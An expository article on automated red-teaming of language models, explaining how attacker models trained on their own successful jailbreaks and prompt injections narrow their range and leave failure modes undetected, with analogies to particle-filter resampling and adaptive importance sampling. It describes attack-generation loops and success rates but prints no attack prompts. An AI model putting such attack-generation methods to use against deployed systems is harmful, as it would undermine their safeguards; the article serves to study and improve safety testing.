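# Self-reinforcing blind spots in automated red-teaming of language models

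## How an attacker model learns from its own successful attacks

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's agreement, to learn how it fails before anyone else does. Attacks on language models are mostly text. Some are questions that draw an offensive answer. Others are jailbreaks (requests worded so that the model drops a safety rule) or prompt injections (instructions planted in an email or web page that an AI agent will read during another task). People can write these tests by hand, but doing so is slow and expensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a second language model write them instead.

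Automated red-teaming has three parts. The attacker writes test inputs, the target (the model under test) replies, and the judge, a classifier or another language model, decides whether each reply counts as a failure. The attack success rate is the share of attacks for which the judge reports a failure. Some publications count test goals instead, and call a goal broken if one attack out of many succeeds.

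The goals usually come from outside the attacker. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), one stage produces a varied list of goals, and a separate stage trains the attacker to achieve them. The paper also describes a recurring problem in automated red-teaming: prompting a model for attacks produces varied ones that seldom work, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) tends to produce nearly the same successful attack repeatedly. An attacker trained on what worked may therefore end up repeating a few kinds of attack and dropping the others, even as the attack success rate, the number most people watch, rises.

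### One pass of the loop

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes the loop in enough detail to follow a single pass. The attacker, an open model with 14 billion parameters, receives 96 harmful requests from a public list and writes 16 attacks for each, 1,536 in all. Its prompt gives the request and describes the setting as an authorised safety evaluation, but includes no strategies or examples, so the attacker has to find its own. The target answers every attack, and the judge marks each answer as a success or failure for the attacker. The reward depends only on this mark, not on whether the attack is novel.

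The training code then compares the 16 attacks on each request with one another. If some succeeded and others failed, all 16 carry a training signal; otherwise, none do. The code randomly selects up to 512 of the attacks that carry a signal and uses them to adjust the attacker, which then writes the next 1,536. Tava ran 24 of these passes in each of three experiments. In two of the experiments, the target also trained on the successful attacks after every second pass.

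After the first pass, the attacker trains only on text it wrote itself. The list of requests is fixed, and no one adds attacks from elsewhere. A weakness that none of the 16 attacks on a request exploits has no effect on the update.

Larger systems add steps to the same basic design. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained alongside a group of targets. In each iteration, the system picks a task, a target, a goal and a place where hostile text could plausibly appear. The attacker may try drafts on the target before it submits a final version, and the system discards those trial runs. An attack that breaks the rules of the scenario scores zero. Otherwise, the target resumes its task with the attack in place, and both sides receive a reward and update.

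### How past successes feed back

In current work, attacker models most commonly learn from their successes through reinforcement learning. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole attack. A policy-gradient update makes each token in an attack more likely in that context if the attack did better than the average for its group, and less likely if it did worse. The reward doesn't indicate which part of the attack made it succeed, so a stock opening phrase that happened to accompany a success gets as much credit as the idea that produced it.

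Clipping and the KL penalty both limit this process. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by about a fifth within one update. The KL penalty works over the longer run. It compares the attacker with the model it started from, token by token, and is zero where the two agree and grows as they diverge. Perez and colleagues included it to stop training from "collapsing to a single, high-reward generation". The developer sets the penalty's weight, and a heavier weight generally makes the attacks more varied but less successful. However strong the penalty is, it can only keep the attacker near the variety that the starting model had, so kinds of attack that the starting model hardly ever wrote remain rare.

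Fine-tuning on successes is simpler. The developer keeps only the attacks that worked and trains the attacker to reproduce them. If the training fits perfectly, the new attacker writes each attack as often as it appeared among the successes, so an attack's frequency depends on how often the old attacker wrote it as well as how often it worked. Perez and colleagues trained for only one pass over the data, partly to preserve variety. If the developer repeats the cycle, each new attacker learns from the successful attacks of the one before.

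The third route puts earlier attacks into the model's prompt as examples to imitate, without changing its weights. Perez and colleagues put five earlier attacks in the prompt, sampled at random with a probability that rose exponentially with the judge's score. On their setting, an attack that scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to enter the prompt as one that scored 0.1. Agents now do something related within a single session. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that sends a draft to a simulator, reads how the target would have reacted, and revises the draft, repeating this several times before it commits to a final attack. That attacker also trains by reinforcement learning, so the routes can be combined.

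### Notation

A few symbols make it easier to say what can go wrong. Let *x* be an input to the target.

- *q*(*x*) is the probability that the attacker writes *x*. It changes with training, and *q*ₜ is its form after *t* passes.
- *p*(*x*) is the usage distribution: the probability of meeting *x* when people actually use the target.
- *s*(*x*) is the probability that the target's reply to *x* is one the judge reports as a failure. It is a probability because the same input can draw different replies.
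- A failure mode *F* is a group of inputs that make the target fail in the same way or for the same reason. *q*(*F*) and *p*(*F*) are the shares of attacks and of real inputs that fall in it.

The attack success rate, counted over attacks, estimates the sum of *q*(*x*)*s*(*x*) over all inputs. The failure rate in use is the sum of *p*(*x*)*s*(*x*). Both rates describe the same target, but they weight its failures differently, and neither bounds the other. For security failures, *p* is especially hard to estimate because it includes inputs from people who will search for attacks that still work.

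Suppose a target has two failure modes, A and B, and attacks on each succeed half the time (the numbers here are invented). At first the attacker spends 10% of its attacks on A, 10% on B and the rest on things that never work. Its success rate is 10%, and with 1,536 attacks per pass it finds about 77 working examples of each. After training, it spends 80% of its attacks on A and one in ten thousand on B. Its success rate has risen to 40%, but it now finds working examples of B in only about one pass out of fourteen. The target is as vulnerable to B as before, and the success rate doesn't show that the attacker has almost stopped trying B. For this reason, an earlier study of the same co-training set-up, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), tracks the distribution of attacks as well as their success.

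B is now a blind spot, or nearly one, meaning a failure mode that the target has but the testing process does not report. Blind spots have other causes too. For example, if the judge fails to recognise some kind of harm, *s*(*x*) is zero for every input that provokes it, and no amount of variety in *q* will reveal it.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Finding that the attacks have become alike isn't enough to show that the tests are missing failures, and showing that the loop is making the problem worse takes further evidence still. People often treat these three claims as one finding.

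**The attacker's output narrows.** This claim concerns only *q*. To support it, a researcher needs attacks on the same goals from before and after the attacker's training, and a measure of variety that unrelated changes don't affect. A common measure is the average distance between embeddings (numerical representations of texts). Tava points out that this distance can fall because the attacks changed in length, even if the range of strategies stayed the same. *CoFiBreak* (2026), which proposes a reward for varied attacks, finds that the harmful intent behind an attack also confounds embedding distance. A second measure, based on wording or labelled strategies, should therefore agree with the first.

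**The narrow attacker misses failures that exist.** This claim depends on both *q* and *s*, and it does not follow from narrowing alone. The attacks that disappeared may never have worked, or may have exploited the same weakness in different words. Even a highly varied attacker can miss a failure mode that lies outside the range of attacks it can write. Testing the claim requires a record of failures from another source, such as human testers, a differently trained attacker, or faults that researchers planted on purpose. One can then count how many of them the attacker finds, on the same budget, before and after it narrows. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide weaker evidence in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their attacker settled on a few framings, and the target they trained against it remained weak on an outside collection of jailbreaks. They write that the narrow set of framings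 may explain this weakness, but confirming that would require a comparison target trained against a more varied attacker.

The claim here is that the loss of variety reinforces itself, with less variety in one round causing still less in the next. Another explanation is that some attacks simply work better against a given target, so any attacker that learns from success will drift towards them. Tava calls this the success edge and distinguishes it from reward reinforcement, in which rewarded attacks become more frequent, collect more of the next round's rewards, and so compound. Tava's records fit both and cannot establish whether reward reinforcement amplifies the success edge. That would take an intervention, such as changing the reward signal while holding everything else fixed. Another possible test is to take several attackers that initially favour different kinds of attack and train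 them against the same frozen target. If they all end up favouring the same kind, the success edge is enough to explain it. If each keeps favouring the kind it started with, even where another kind works as well, reward reinforcement is contributing.

### Who trains such attackers, and for what

Laboratories use automated attackers to find failures, estimate risk and produce training data for safer models. A narrowing range of attacks harms each of these uses differently.

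When the aim is to find failures, a narrow attacker wastes search on variants of known attacks, from which the developer learns little. But it can still make a discovery serious enough to justify the whole effort. OpenAI reports that its attacker for the Atlas browser agent found a new class of prompt injections, which led to a security update in December 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacker's successor found a working attack in 84% of a set of scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human testers. This result measures success only within given scenarios, and Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that the model did not consider. When Anthropic announced its browser safeguards for Claude Opus 4.5, it said that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attacks.

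An attacker model's blind spots make risk estimates misleading. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* presents automated red-teaming as a measurable way to track improvements in security, and Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) warns that defences tested only on fixed attacks give "a false sense of security". Testing with an attacker that adapts gives a better estimate, but the result still depends heavily on the attacker.

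Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests with Shade, an attacker from the company Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards, 2.68% of attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then built a version trained for longer and on more diverse attacks, which succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same scenarios. Part of the Opus 5 result comes from an older model that answers when a safety filter intervenes. The success rate against Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such stand-in in the earlier test, rose from 0.3% to 19.47%. Anthropic regards the newer attacker as a stress test more permissive than real threats. The results show that a low success rate may be due more to a weak attacker than to a strong target, but they don't show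 how much of the increase came from diversity, because training time changed too.

When an attacker's output is used to train the target model, the attacker's narrow range carries over to the target's defenses. Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini on injections that its automated system had generated. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, an internal model trained with as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. A target trained on such data learns to resist the attacks it contains, and *CoFiBreak* notes that a collapsed attacker leaves other failure modes underrepresented in safeguard training.

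If the same attacker is used both to train a target and to test it, the test will tend to miss the same attacks that training missed. OpenAI reports that only about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections still works against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate would be this low if the model had almost no failures left, but it would also be this low if the remaining failures came from attacks that GPT-Red seldom writes. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on human-written injections from the same public competition and found no genuine successes. The model's resistance was lower, between just over 50% and 89%, on strong GPT-Red attacks and whole task domains that they had kept out of its training.

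## Particle filters: how resampling loses variety

A loop that copies what worked and drops what failed can lose variety for several reasons, which are hard to separate inside a language model. A particle filter has the same copying step but is much easier to inspect. Engineers use particle filters to estimate something they can't observe directly, such as a robot's position or the state of the atmosphere, as it changes over a series of noisy measurements. The filter keeps a population of guesses, called particles, and its user can count the distinct ones and trace each back to its parent. This has let statisticians work out when such a population narrows and how fast, and some of the losses occur even when every particle is equally good.

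### One step of the filter

The simplest version, the bootstrap filter, dates from 1993. *Generative Model Proposal based Particle Filtering for Data Assimilation* (Nagda, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes its cycle. The filter proposes new guesses by moving each of its *N* particles forward at random, following a model of how the system changes. When a new measurement arrives, the filter weights each particle by how probable that measurement would be if the guess were right, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. It then resamples by drawing *N* particles from the current set, with replacement, each with a probability equal to its weight, and resets all the weights to 1/*N*. Resampling usually makes several copies of heavy particles and often drops light ones. The copies are identical until the next proposal moves them apart.

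Other versions draw the new guesses from a different distribution, called the proposal. To correct for this, the filter gives each guess an importance weight, which is its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the proposal. In the bootstrap filter, most of that ratio cancels, leaving only the probability of the measurement.

In a red-teaming loop, the attacker's writing corresponds to the proposal step, the judge's score to the weight, and training on successes to resampling. The match is loose because a language model keeps a small probability on almost any text, so a kind of attack can become very rare without disappearing. Training on one attack also changes the probability of similar attacks, whereas a filter copies particles one at a time.

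### Weight degeneracy and sample impoverishment

Without resampling, each particle's weight is multiplied at every step by how well the particle explains the new measurement. A particle that explains each measurement 20% less well than its rival has about 1% of the rival's weight after twenty steps. Soon a few particles have nearly all the weight, and the filter uses most of its computation on particles that barely affect its estimates. This is called weight degeneracy. Koskela, Johansen and colleagues note in *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) that in most cases the variance of the filter's estimates then grows exponentially with the number of steps.

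The usual measure of the problem is the effective sample size, or ESS:

ESS = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

When the weights sum to one, the effective sample size (ESS) is one divided by the sum of their squares. It equals *N*, the number of particles, if all the weights are the same and 1 if one particle has all the weight. Suppose one of ten particles has a weight of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each. The squares sum to 0.8281 + 0.0009 = 0.829, so the ten particles have an ESS of about 1.2.

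Resampling evens out the weights but removes particles. Ten independent draws from this set contain fewer than two distinct particles on average, and in 39% of cases all ten are copies of the heavy one. This loss of distinct particles is called sample impoverishment. Li, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Fight sample degeneracy and impoverishment in particle filters*, write that unbiased resampling converts degeneracy directly into impoverishment, so the worse the degeneracy before resampling, the worse the impoverishment after it.

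The ESS doesn't measure this loss of variety. In the example, it jumps from 1.2 to 10, its maximum, when resampling eliminates eight or nine of the ten guesses. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, therefore track how many founding particles still have descendants and how many distinct particles remain at the end.

### When one particle takes all the weight

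Resampling would do less harm if the weights stayed fairly even, but in problems with many dimensions they usually don't. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, studied a single update as the number of dimensions *d* and the number of particles *n* both grow without limit. They proved that the weights collapse, meaning the largest tends to one, if log *n* grows more slowly than the cube root of *d*, provided that the measurement errors are independent and identically distributed and meet some technical conditions. When the guesses and the errors are both Gaussian, they argued, collapse occurs whenever log *n* grows more slowly than *d*. If log *n* grows faster than *d* in that case, the filter's estimates converge to the right answer.

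In their simulations, the largest weight moved towards one as the dimension rose from 10 to 50 to 100, even though they also raised the number of particles from 316 to 17,676 to 100,000. Errors with much heavier tails slowed this collapse but didn't prevent it.

This happens because the logarithm of a weight is a sum of many small contributions, one from each measured quantity. Across particles, this sum roughly follows a normal distribution, and its variance grows with the number of contributions. Taking the exponential turns differences between sums into ratios between weights. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) puts the gap between the log-weights of the two heaviest particles at around 1/√(2 log *N*) standard deviations, which shrinks very slowly as *N*, the number of particles, grows. With 1,000 particles and a standard deviation of 20, a typical gap makes the heaviest particle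 about 200 times as heavy as the next. With a million particles, the factor is still about 45.

Snyder, in *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional systems*, relates collapse to the variance of the log-weights, τ². When collapse is well advanced, the inverse of the largest weight averages about 1 + √(2 log *N*)/τ. To keep that average steady as τ² grows, the number of particles, *N*, has to grow as exp(τ²/2). A variance of 20 requires about e¹⁰, or 22,000 particles, and a variance of 40 requires about 485 million.

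These figures indicate scale but don't guarantee that the filter will work. At a variance of 20 and 22,000 particles, the formula gives an average inverse weight of 2, so one particle would hold roughly half the total weight. The approximation is also unreliable at these values, because it assumes √(log *N*) is much smaller than τ.

In the companion paper, *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008) made the Gaussian result rigorous under a slightly stricter condition. They proved that the weights collapse when log *n* times log *d* is small compared with *d*, where *d* counts only the directions that the measurements inform. They also showed that collapse depends on an effective dimension rather than this raw count. The effective dimension adds up how much the guesses vary in each measured direction relative to the measurement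 noise. If this sum stays finite as more directions are added, the weights don't collapse. *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) likewise ties the required number of particles to the variance of the log-likelihood rather than to dimension itself, though its example with 200 dimensions needed at least 10¹¹ particles.

The theorems are relevant to red-teaming when someone computes importance weights for attacks, for instance to estimate from an attacker's results how often the model fails in ordinary use. The probability of an attack is a product over its tokens, so its log-weight is a sum with one term per token, and the variance of that sum may well exceed 20 for long attacks. But the terms aren't independent, so the rule is only a warning.

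When training uses pass-or-fail marks, every success has the same weight and every failure has none, so the effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of successes and no single attack can dominate the batch. The examples that Perez and colleagues put in their attacker's prompt are closer to the filter's problem, since a few high-scoring attacks could crowd out the rest.

### How variety disappears when all weights are equal

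If only one of 100 equally weighted particles lies in some region R, a random draw misses R with probability 0.99. Multinomial resampling, the simplest scheme, makes 100 independent draws, so a single step leaves R empty with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. With two particles in R the probability is 13%, and with five it is 0.6%.

Region R's expected share of the particles doesn't change, because in the runs where it survives it often gains a copy or two. But once R has no particles, resampling can't restore it. If the filter keeps resampling with equal weights and no particle moves between regions, R eventually holds either none of the particles or all of them. Its expected share remains 1%, so it ends up with all of them in 1% of runs and none in the other 99%.

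This adds chance to the explanations for narrowing that Tava distinguishes, the success edge and reward reinforcement. Chance can matter in Tava's loop because the groups are small. If the attacker writes one kind of attack 5% of the time, a set of 16 attacks on one request has a 44% chance of containing none of that kind, which then gets no credit from the set, however well it works. Repeating training with different random seeds could help separate the explanations. Pure chance would remove different kinds of attack in different runs, whereas a large success edge would tend to remove the same ones.

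Systematic resampling avoids the loss of R in this example. Douc, Cappé and Moulines (2005) explain the procedure in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*. Both multinomial and systematic resampling can be described by laying the weights end to end along a line of length one. Multinomial resampling picks *N* independent, uniformly random points on the line. Systematic resampling picks one random point in the first 1/*N* of the line, then places the others at intervals of 1/*N*. When all the weights equal 1/*N*, each particle's segment contains one point, so resampling keeps exactly one copy of each particle.

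The protection weakens as soon as the weights differ. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that under systematic resampling, a particle with weight *w* below 1/*N* gets no copies with probability 1 − *Nw* and one copy otherwise. If the only particle in a region has a weight that is always 10% below average, it has a 10% chance of disappearing at each step and about a 65% chance of disappearing within ten steps.

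#### Why the survivors share an ancestor

Even if a filter always holds 100 different guesses, they may all descend from one early particle. Under multinomial resampling, the chance that two particles were copied from the same parent is the sum of the squared weights, which, as Koskela and colleagues note, is one divided by the ESS. With 100 equally weighted particles, two lineages merge with probability 1/100 at each step back in time, so they merge after 100 steps on average. If uneven weights keep the ESS at 10, they merge after about ten steps on average.

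Larger groups of particles take longer to trace back to a common ancestor, but in the limit that Koskela and colleagues derived, the expected time for any fixed number of particles grows only in proportion to *N*. Before that ancestor, the whole group shares a single history. In *Scalable Bayesian inference for time-discretised Markov jump processes via exchangeable particle Gibbs* (2026), most of 100 paths traced backwards from the end of one run share the same early ancestors. In a long run, an estimate about the distant past depends on practically a single draw, according to *Efficient particle-based online smoothing in general hidden Markov models* (2014).

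Random moves at each proposal step make the current guesses differ, which hides the loss of variety from resampling. If those moves are small, the new guesses stay close to the surviving ancestor. Similarly, a collection of attacks could contain hundreds of different wordings that all descend from one early success.

### The standard repairs and their limits

The easiest fix is to resample less often, commonly only when the ESS falls below *N*/2. Each step without resampling preserves lineages but lets the weights drift further apart, so the rule reduces impoverishment but increases degeneracy. The rule can also trigger resampling too late. If one measurement drops the ESS from 80 to 2, the resampling that follows removes most of the population at once.

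Better resampling schemes reduce the loss of variety due to chance. Stratified resampling draws one random point in each interval of length 1/*N*. Residual resampling gives every particle the whole-number part of its expected copies and draws only the remainder at random. Douc and colleagues proved that both add no more variance than multinomial resampling. Systematic resampling usually performs about as well, but they found a counterexample to the same guarantee. If the population alternates between two values, the evenly spaced points can line up with the pattern, and adding particles then doesn't reduce the variance. Shuffling the particles first largely removes the problem. All of these schemes still discard low-weight particles by design, so they don't protect a region whose weight is wrongly low.

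Tempering raises the weights to a power between zero and one before resampling, which makes them more even. In the earlier example, taking square roots and rescaling lowers the heavy particle's weight from 0.91 to 0.51 and raises the ESS from 1.2 to about 3.4. The filter then samples from a flatter distribution than the intended one, which it has to approach through intermediate steps. Bickel and colleagues showed that a fixed power doesn't prevent collapse as dimension grows, and conjectured that very large problems would need too many intermediate steps to be practical.

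A filter can also move its particles after resampling. Roughening adds a little random noise to each copy so that duplicates separate. A more careful method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which proposes a change to a particle and accepts or rejects it by a rule that leaves the intended distribution unchanged. Well-designed moves can overcome the loss of ancestral paths, but *A Stable Particle Filter in High-Dimensions* (2014) notes that they require extra computation. Small moves spread particles around the surviving regions but seldom reach a distant region that the filter has lost. Larger moves reach further, but the filter will reject most of them if good guesses are rare.

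Another option is to divide the population into islands that resample separately. Ten islands of ten particles keep at least ten lineages alive, because no island can replace another's particles. Inside each island, though, variety disappears faster. With equal weights and multinomial resampling, two particles in the same island share an ancestor ten steps back on average, compared with 100 steps in an undivided population of 100. Separation can also leave some islands with poor guesses indefinitely. Exchanging particles between islands avoids this, but then one island's particles can replace another's again. *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* (2025) describes a related method that groups particles by ancestry to maintain diversity.

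These repairs mostly slow the loss of regions the filter has already found. Whether it finds new regions depends on the proposal distribution, and proposals that adapt to past samples have their own problems.

### Particle filters that write solutions

Recent work applies particle filters to language models. Each particle is a partly written solution to a problem, and the model proposes its next step. A process reward model, trained to score unfinished solutions, supplies the particles' weights. The filter copies the promising partial solutions and drops the rest. No model is trained during these experiments, so they isolate the effect of resampling on text.

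In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the reward model was overconfident about early steps. On 128 mathematics problems, its scores for the first 1,000 tokens of solutions were higher than the estimated chance that the finished solutions would be correct. A filter that relies on such scores commits to a few beginnings before there is much evidence for any of them, which the paper calls premature exploitation.

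Their remedy is to temper, or flatten, the resampling weights when the ESS falls to half of *N* or below, with more flattening at lower ESS. The filter does this only in the first half of the steps, when the scores are least informative. They tested it on four small Qwen models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, using 2 to 32 particles and the same reward model throughout.

The table gives results for two of the models on AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaged over five runs. The first pair of figures weights all population sizes equally, and the second gives more weight to small ones.

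| Model and test | Plain filter, all sizes (%) | With flattening, all sizes (%) | Plain filter, mostly small (%) | With flattening, mostly small (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 9.0 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 21.0 | 18.1 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 19.8 | 25.1 | 17.6 | 22.0 |

Flattening helped clearly on the AIME 2025 problems and less consistently on the 2024 ones. Giannone and colleagues write that its advantage is greatest with small populations, but on the 2024 problems the plain filter did better when small populations were given the most weight. Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points and the smaller differences mean little.

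The length of the solutions also mattered. With up to 12,000 tokens per solution, Qwen3-1.7B scored 38.9% on AIME 2025 with flattening and 26.6% with the plain filter. Writing complete solutions independently and picking the one with the best score gave 28.8%, so the plain filter did slightly worse than not resampling. With 4,000 tokens, the plain filter scored slightly higher than flattening, at 20.0% against 18.9%. This fits the idea that early pruning does the most damage when much of the solution is still to be written, though it is one comparison on one small model.

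Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that flattening can soften an overconfident score but can't correct one that is consistently wrong. The same group's follow-up, *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), replaces the reward model's score with the writing model's own uncertainty. This signal is noisier, and a single brief drop in uncertainty could in theory pull the whole population towards a flawed solution.

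Ahmadi and colleagues changed the resampling step by using Chopthin, an existing method that lets weights stay unequal after resampling as long as the largest is no more than about 5.8 times the smallest. Chopthin splits heavy particles, leaves middling ones alone, and gives light particles at least as good a chance of survival as systematic resampling would. In their main test, which ran a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, systematic resampling left an average of 13.0 distinct solutions out of 32, and Chopthin left 15.2.

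The increase was modest, but Chopthin still raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 32 in 13 of 15 settings (three models on five benchmarks). It didn't reliably improve accuracy when the final answer was chosen in the usual way, at random in proportion to weight, because the weights didn't favour the correct solutions. When each distinct solution counted as one vote instead, the combined method matched or beat the original filter in 14 of the 15 settings, by up to 10.6 percentage points.

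## Adaptive importance sampling: why a missed region stays missed

Adaptive importance sampling changes the distribution that new guesses come from, whereas a particle filter copies or drops individual guesses. This makes it closer to what training does to an attacker. Statisticians use it to estimate averages and small probabilities, such as the chance that a bridge will fail. Each new distribution depends on what guesses from the earlier ones found, so a failure region that they all missed can stay missed, even while the estimates look increasingly precise.

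### The importance sampling estimate

Ordinary sampling needs many draws to measure rare failures. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calculates that estimating a probability ε with a standard error of 10% of ε takes about 100/ε draws, or 10¹¹ draws for a one-in-a-billion event. Importance sampling draws from a proposal *q* that produces failures more often than the usage distribution *p*, then corrects for the difference.

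The correction takes one line of algebra. Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure rate in use by *q*(*x*) doesn't change the total:

Σ *p*(*x*)*s*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *s*(*x*)

The right-hand side is an average over draws from *q*. With *n* draws, the estimate is therefore

(1/*n*) Σ *f*ᵢ · *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

where *f*ᵢ is 1 if draw *i* caused a failure and 0 if it didn't. An input that *q* produces ten times as often as *p* counts for a tenth as much.

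The algebra works only if *q*(*x*) is above zero wherever *p*(*x*)*s*(*x*) is. Under this support condition, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. If *q* never produces inputs from some failure region B, the estimate settles at the true rate minus B's contribution, however many draws the tester makes. A language model usually meets the condition, unless its sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. But if *q* produces inputs from B with a probability of one in a million, a tester making 10,000 draws has only about a 1% chance of seeing one.

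Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, because the variance depends on how well *q* fits the problem. If each input either always or never causes a failure, the ideal proposal is *p* restricted to the inputs that do. Every weight then equals the failure rate, so the variance is zero. Building this proposal requires already knowing the failure rate, so people approximate the proposal instead.

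A poor approximation can waste most of the draws. Owen estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. Quadrupling the average length of every task gave an effective sample size of only 4.9 from 10,000 draws, with 43% of the weight on one draw. It worked much better to quadruple the average length of only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 draws, the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000 with a standard error of about 1%, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with ordinary sampling. Owen could choose these tasks because the project's structure was known. Without such knowledge, a sampler has to learn its proposal from its own draws.

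### Refitting the proposal to its own draws

An adaptive sampler draws from its current proposal, weights each draw, refits the proposal to the weighted draws, and repeats. To estimate a failure rate, the sampler weights each draw by *f*ᵢ*p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ), so draws that cause no failure do not affect the refit.

*Convergence of Adaptive Mixtures of Importance Sampling Schemes* (Douc, Guillin and colleagues, 2007) describes population Monte Carlo, one family of such methods. It resamples the draws by weight, as a particle filter does, and builds the next proposal around the resampled draws. In one version, the proposal is a mixture of several fixed rules for making new draws from old ones. Each rule's share of the mixture in the next round equals its draws' share of the total weight in the current round. If a rule makes no draws in some round, or all its draws have zero weight, its share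 drops to zero and stays there.

*Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (Cornuet, Marin and colleagues, 2009) describes another method, which keeps the draws from every round. After each round, it recomputes all the weights, dividing by the average of all the proposals so far instead of only the one that made the draw. This stops a bad early proposal from dominating the results with a few enormous weights. But old draws carry no information about places where none of them landed. Cornuet and colleagues describe adaptive samplers as having a "what-you-get-is-what-you-see" nature and write that it is quite difficult to recover from a poor starting sample. In their main test, they used half of all their draws in the first round.

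The cross-entropy method is for events in which some quantity exceeds a threshold. It refits a simple proposal, such as a Gaussian, by matching its average to the weighted average of the draws that exceeded the threshold. If no draw did, this formula becomes zero divided by zero. The method then lowers the threshold to a level that some draws reached, refits to those draws, and gradually raises the threshold again.

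Owen tried this on two independent standard normal variables, starting from the centre and taking ten steps of 1,000 draws each. When the event was that both variables exceed 6, the proposal moved towards the correct region. When the event was that at least one of them exceeds 6, there were two main failure regions, one for each variable. These regions are mirror images, so neither was easier to find or more rewarding. The proposal moved to one of them by chance and refitting kept it there, so the estimate came out at about half the true probability.

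The refit itself shows why the sampler doesn't correct this. Many versions choose the settings θ of the proposal that maximise

Σ *w*ᵢ log *q*_θ(*x*ᵢ)

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of draw *i*. The sum includes only inputs that the sampler has drawn. If none of them lies in region B, the sum is the same whether B is full of failures or has none, so the sampler makes the same update in both cases. That update usually makes B harder to find. The proposal's probabilities have to sum to one, so concentrating on known failures takes probability away from other places.

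Importance weights work against this if a draw eventually lands in B, because the less often *q* samples B, the larger the weight on that draw. An attacker trained on pass-or-fail marks lacks this correction, because all its successes on a given request get the same credit.

### A worked example

Suppose a system has two failure regions, A and B. In use, an input has a 0.001 probability of falling in each region, and every input in either region fails, so the true failure rate is 0.002. After several rounds of adaptation, the proposal puts 99% of its draws in A, spread as in use. It puts one in a million in B and the rest on inputs that never fail. A draw in A then has a weight of 0.001/0.99, or about 0.00101, and a draw in B has a weight of 0.001/0.000001, or 1,000.

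In 10,000 draws, the chance of missing B is (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. If B is missed, the estimate is almost exactly 0.001, half the truth. The standard error calculated from the draws is about 0.000001, or 0.1% of the estimate. The effective sample size also looks excellent, because all the failing draws have equal weights.

In nearly all of the remaining 1% of runs, a single draw lands in B. It adds 1,000/10,000 = 0.1 to the estimate, which becomes 0.101, about fifty times the truth. The average over all runs is still right:

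0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.101 ≈ 0.002

The estimator is unbiased, but no single run gives an answer close to 0.002. An analyst who saw one result of 0.101 among many of 0.001 might well discard it as an outlier and lose the only evidence of B.

The true standard error is about 0.01, roughly 10,000 times the estimate from most runs. Reducing the true standard error to 10% of the failure rate would take about 25 million draws from this proposal, but only about 50,000 from *p*. Adaptation has therefore made the sampler 500 times less efficient while making its results look far more precise.

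A single draw in B would also disrupt the next refit. It would have a weight of 1,000, while all the draws in A would have a combined weight of about 10, so the refitted proposal would put about 99% of its probability on B and very little on A.

### Defensive mixtures

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed drawing a fixed share λ of the samples from *p* itself. The combined proposal is λ*p*(*x*) + (1 − λ)*q*(*x*), which is never less than λ*p*(*x*), so no weight can exceed 1/λ. The variance is then at most about 1/λ times that of ordinary sampling. Hesterberg generally used shares between 10% and 50%.

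This protection can add little error. In one of Hesterberg's tests, a proposal aimed at the top 1% of a normal distribution estimated the probability of that tail well but the distribution's average very badly. Taking 10% of the draws from the original distribution raised the mean squared error for the tail only from 0.068 to 0.075, compared with 2.475 for ordinary sampling, and cut the error for the average from about 16 to about 0.1.

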